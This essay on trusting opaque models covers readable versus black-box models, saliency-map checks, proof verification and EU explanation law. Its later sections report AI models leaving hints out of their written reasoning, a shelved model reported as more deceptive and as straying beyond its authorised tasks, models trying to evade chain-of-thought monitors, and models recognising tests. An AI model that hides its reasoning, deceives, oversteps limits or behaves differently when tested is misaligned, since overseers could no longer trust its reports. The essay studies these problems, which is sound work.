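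Even a perfect test score leaves some doubt. If a model fails with probability p on each case, it will pass n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 tests, that probability is 5% when p is about 0.003. So after 1,000 passes, a tester can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. If people use the model a million times a day, it could still fail nearly 3,000 times a day.

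This calculation assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the model will meet. That assumption fails when a model has an unexpected capability. The pneumonia models could only estimate a risk from a list of features, but people can ask a language model for nearly anything, and its makers can test only the abilities they have thought of. If the tests include no questions about breaking into computers, 1,000 perfect answers about cooking and tax provide no evidence about whether the model can break into one.

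### Should people use only models they can read?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models that are readable from the start for decisions with serious consequences. She says that when the data is a table of meaningful features, such as age and number of previous arrests, simple and complicated models usually perform about equally well. A readable model also makes mistakes in the data easier to find. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed the results by at most 1%, but interpreting the results and correcting the data improved them significantly.

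Her main example is COMPAS, a program used by American courts to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a learned model that predicts an arrest within two years for these people and for nobody else:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

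COMPAS and the short model had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. The short model is also easier to use correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms, which have 130 entries, will contain a mistake. Because COMPAS is secret, judges may not know that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Anyone who reads the short list can see that it ignores this too, and can object to its treating young men differently from young women.

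However, COMPAS is weak evidence about learned models. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and that it would probably be readable if the company published it. The example therefore shows that courts may be paying for a model that doesn't need to be secret. The pneumonia study is better evidence for her argument, because it compared learned models and the readable ones did about as well as the others.

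Rudin's argument is less convincing for pictures and text, where the inputs are pixels and tokens. She accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, though she thinks people can make such models partly readable. Models also become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues trained another model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. A doctor could see the six most important terms for a patient, but hardly anyone would study all 4,000 terms.

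Rudin suggests that the law might forbid a black box for certain serious decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Such a rule seems reasonable for predicting arrests or pneumonia deaths. It would not affect a language model that writes software, because nobody has a readable program that can do the same work.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine does not meet the standard that critics set for black boxes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, believing this would stop the cancer from coming back, until clinical trials proved them wrong. London concludes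 that careful testing matters more than explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice" if more patients die because the simpler model is less accurate.

London is right that people can know that something works without knowing why. But the best evidence about drugs and operations comes from trials in which doctors give some patients the treatment and compare them with others. A held-out test only compares a model's predictions with the records of patients whom doctors have already treated. To test a model as they would a drug, researchers would give it to some doctors, chosen at random, and see whether their patients did better or worse than other doctors' patients. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues proposed this in 1997. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors the output of a mortality model reduced the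 use of hospital resources without harming the patients.

Reading the rule revealed the asthma problem without putting anyone at risk. A trial of the pneumonia network could have revealed it too, but only by sending some asthmatic patients home. A drug is the same chemical in every hospital, but a model may depend on local practices, such as which patients go straight to intensive care. A successful trial in one hospital is therefore weaker evidence about other hospitals when it tests a model than when it tests a drug.

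The charge of prejudice also has a practical reply. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that designers have a reason to take readability seriously because doctors may prefer a readable system to a more accurate black box. A model's accuracy doesn't help patients if their doctors ignore it. After reviewing arguments on both sides, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own in medicine, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

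### Reliable for whom?

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* that a person is justified in believing the result of a model they can't follow if it comes from a process that usually produces correct results. They call this view *computational reliabilism*. Most people trust a thermometer on similar grounds. Evidence that a process is reliable can include tests against known answers, checks that small changes do not greatly alter the results, and a record of past successes and failures.

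A process can be reliable in general but unreliable for a particular kind of case. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. Suppose that 5% of patients have asthma, and that a model is right about 99% of the others but wrong about all the asthmatics, whom it would send home. It is still right about 94% of patients. Before relying on that figure, a doctor has to know whether the patient belongs to a group for which it is misleading, and an explanation might reveal this.

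In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, a reply to Durán and Jongsma, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) distinguish epistemic from normative justification, or roughly, having good reason to believe something from having good reason to act on it. A 95% chance that a tumour is malignant is a good reason to believe that it is, but a surgeon still has to consider how much harm the operation would do if the tumour were benign. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that several critics worried that reliability might be necessary but not sufficient for trust.

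Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that *link uncertainty*, much more than opacity, prevents a model from helping people understand the world. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting a model to the real thing it represents, and she thinks critics often blame opacity for the problems it causes. She discusses a model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling, which anyone can run with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, although no coin needs more than 30% of its neighbours to be like itself. The model is completely transparent, but to explain segregation in real cities with it, researchers need evidence that real people move for this reason, and they had little until years later.

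Sullivan is writing about understanding, not about whether to act on a prediction, but her point applies well to the pneumonia case. The rule "asthma lowers risk" is very easy to read. It was dangerous because it left out why asthmatic patients survived, and people who knew about intensive care had to supply that reason. They could do so only because they had seen the rule. Nobody can look for evidence about a pattern without knowing that the model uses it, so opacity still matters even if link uncertainty is the deeper problem.

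### Explanations added afterwards

Many researchers try to keep the accurate black box and add an explanation to it. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Boris Babic and colleagues distinguish this *explainable* AI from *interpretable* models, which people can read directly. In explainable AI, a readable function imitates the black box, which still makes the decisions.

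Rudin objects that such an explanation has to be wrong in some cases. If it matched the black box in every case, people could use the explanation instead. If it matches 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which.

An explanation of a model can also produce the same answers as the model in a different way. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula to COMPAS's scores, with race as one of its variables, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Rudin points out that the formula could have reproduced the scores even if COMPAS never used race, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data. The formula may therefore not describe how COMPAS works, though this does not show that COMPAS is fair.

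*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can help doctors understand how a system behaves and make them more accurate when they work with it. This is plausible, but the explanation has to depend on the model, and some popular kinds of explanation barely do.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested several methods of making heat maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting near the output. A heat map that reflects what the network learned should then change a great deal. Maps from some methods did, but those from others, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed even after much of what the network had learned was gone. These maps mostly traced the edges of objects, as a simple edge-detecting program does without any training. The researchers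 also trained networks on pictures with randomly shuffled labels, and some methods again produced maps much like those from networks trained on the correct labels.

A person looking at such a heat map sees the outline of a bird and concludes that the network recognised the bird. In Rudin's example, the maps of one photograph for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look much the same. Passing these checks does not prove that a heat map is right. The map that highlighted the text in the corner of the horse pictures became convincing only when researchers removed the text and the classifier's answer changed.

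### Can a language model explain itself?

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a much better explanation than a heat map. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it reflects what led to the answer:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint, such as a note in the file that appears to give the answer.
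3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often its written reasoning mentions the hint.

After correction for random changes of answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In another experiment, models were rewarded during training for choosing a hinted wrong answer. They learned to choose that answer almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases.

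In another 2025 study, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues used no hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Sometimes a model said yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, so at least one argument must have been a rationalisation. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it was allowed to reason at length. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the large differences between them are a good reason not to apply the figures to newer ones.

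The results also depend on how hard the task is. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so it may never mention the hint. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made the tasks difficult enough that the models had to work through them in writing, and found that the models then had much more difficulty hiding what they were doing. So written reasoning seems more useful for detecting a complicated plan than a simple bias. For example, a model may need only one step to reject a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and its written reasoning may discuss income instead.

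### Checking the answer instead of the model

People don't need to know how a model reached an answer when they can check the answer themselves. If a program factors 8,051 into 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm the result, even if the program found them by a lucky guess.

The most impressive example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude and released on 20 November 2026, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At one line per second, a person would need more than six months without sleep to read it. The Lean community certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*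 (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026).

Mathematicians could trust the proof without knowing how Claude found it or whether it had described its own reasoning honestly, provided that three other conditions held. The program that checks the steps had to work, which is why independent checks are useful. The proof could not contain extra assumptions or gaps marked to be filled in later, and a computer can list those. A person also had to confirm that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis, because a computer would also certify a correct proof of something else. This is easier than reading the whole proof because the statement and the definitions behind it are far shorter. Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed a second version of only 76,000 lines.

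Mathematicians can rely on a theorem once its proof has been checked, even though they may take years to understand which ideas in the proof matter and what else those ideas can do.

A diagnosis is different, because no program can check it against a complete description of the patient's body. A biopsy may show whether the diagnosis is right, but often the only evidence comes later, after treatment has affected the outcome, as it had for the asthmatic patients.

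Loans are worse in one respect, because a bank only finds out whether the applicants it approved repay. Suppose that a bank's model approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of them fail to repay. The bank learns that the model was right about 95% of the people it approved, but learns nothing about the 300 it rejected. Its records would look the same even if 280 of those 300 would have repaid. The bank could lend to a few rejected applicants at random to find out, but that costs money, and it still wouldn't show a particular applicant why the model rejected them.

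### What European law requires

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. People subject to such decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars disagreed for years about whether this meant a right to an explanation.

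In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough. If a company says that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

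The court suggested it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank might say, for example, that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed $1,000 less. Rudin had criticised this kind of explanation, partly because the smallest change that would reverse the decision may differ from person to person. But one advantage over a heat map or a written justification is that anyone with access to the model can check it by changing the debt and running the model again. A bank can run this test on a model it doesn't understand, so the ruling does not amount to a ban on black boxes.

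Under Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, someone seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems also has the right to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This covers systems that assess creditworthiness, but not most diagnostic software, which the Act treats as high-risk under separate rules for medical devices. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for these provisions, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so the court's reading of the GDPR is the more reliable guide.

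These laws mostly give rights to the person affected. Lazar argues that when computer systems govern people, those in power also owe explanations to the whole political community, because people should be able to tell whether that power is used legitimately. A rejected loan applicant can learn what would have changed one decision, but someone would have to examine many decisions together to find out whether the bank holds everyone to the same standard.

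### Judging a model by its behaviour

Companies that build large language models can't wait until somebody understands them, so they mostly judge them by what they do. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

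This was a sensible use of behavioural evidence, because one clear failure proves that a model can behave badly, even if nobody knows why it failed. In the same way, a car maker that sees the brakes fail in a test can keep the car off the road before anyone knows the cause.

Passing a set of tests is weaker evidence about a model than failing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 new models have a serious fault, and that the tests catch three quarters of the faulty models and never fail a good one. Then 85 models pass, and five of those, or about 6%, still have faults of the kind the tests miss. A company that keeps adjusting a failed model until it passes may remove the fault, or may only train the model not to show it in the tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements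 were slowing releases.

A model may also behave better in a test because it recognises the test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested.
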